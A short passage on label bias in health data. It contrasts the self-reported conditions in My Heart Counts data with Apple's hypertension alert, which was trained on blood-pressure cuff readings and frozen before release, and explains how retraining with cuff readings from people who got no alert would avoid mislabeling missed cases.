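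The type of label determines how exposed a system is to this. The medical conditions in the new My Heart Counts data are self-reported, so a person with undiagnosed hypertension would normally be recorded as not having it. Apple trained its alert on blood-pressure cuff readings, which can reveal hypertension whether or not the watch has ever sent an alert. Apple also froze the algorithm before release, so it does not learn continuously from users. If Apple retrains it, collecting cuff readings from people who never received an alert would keep those the watch missed from being labeled as not having hypertension.
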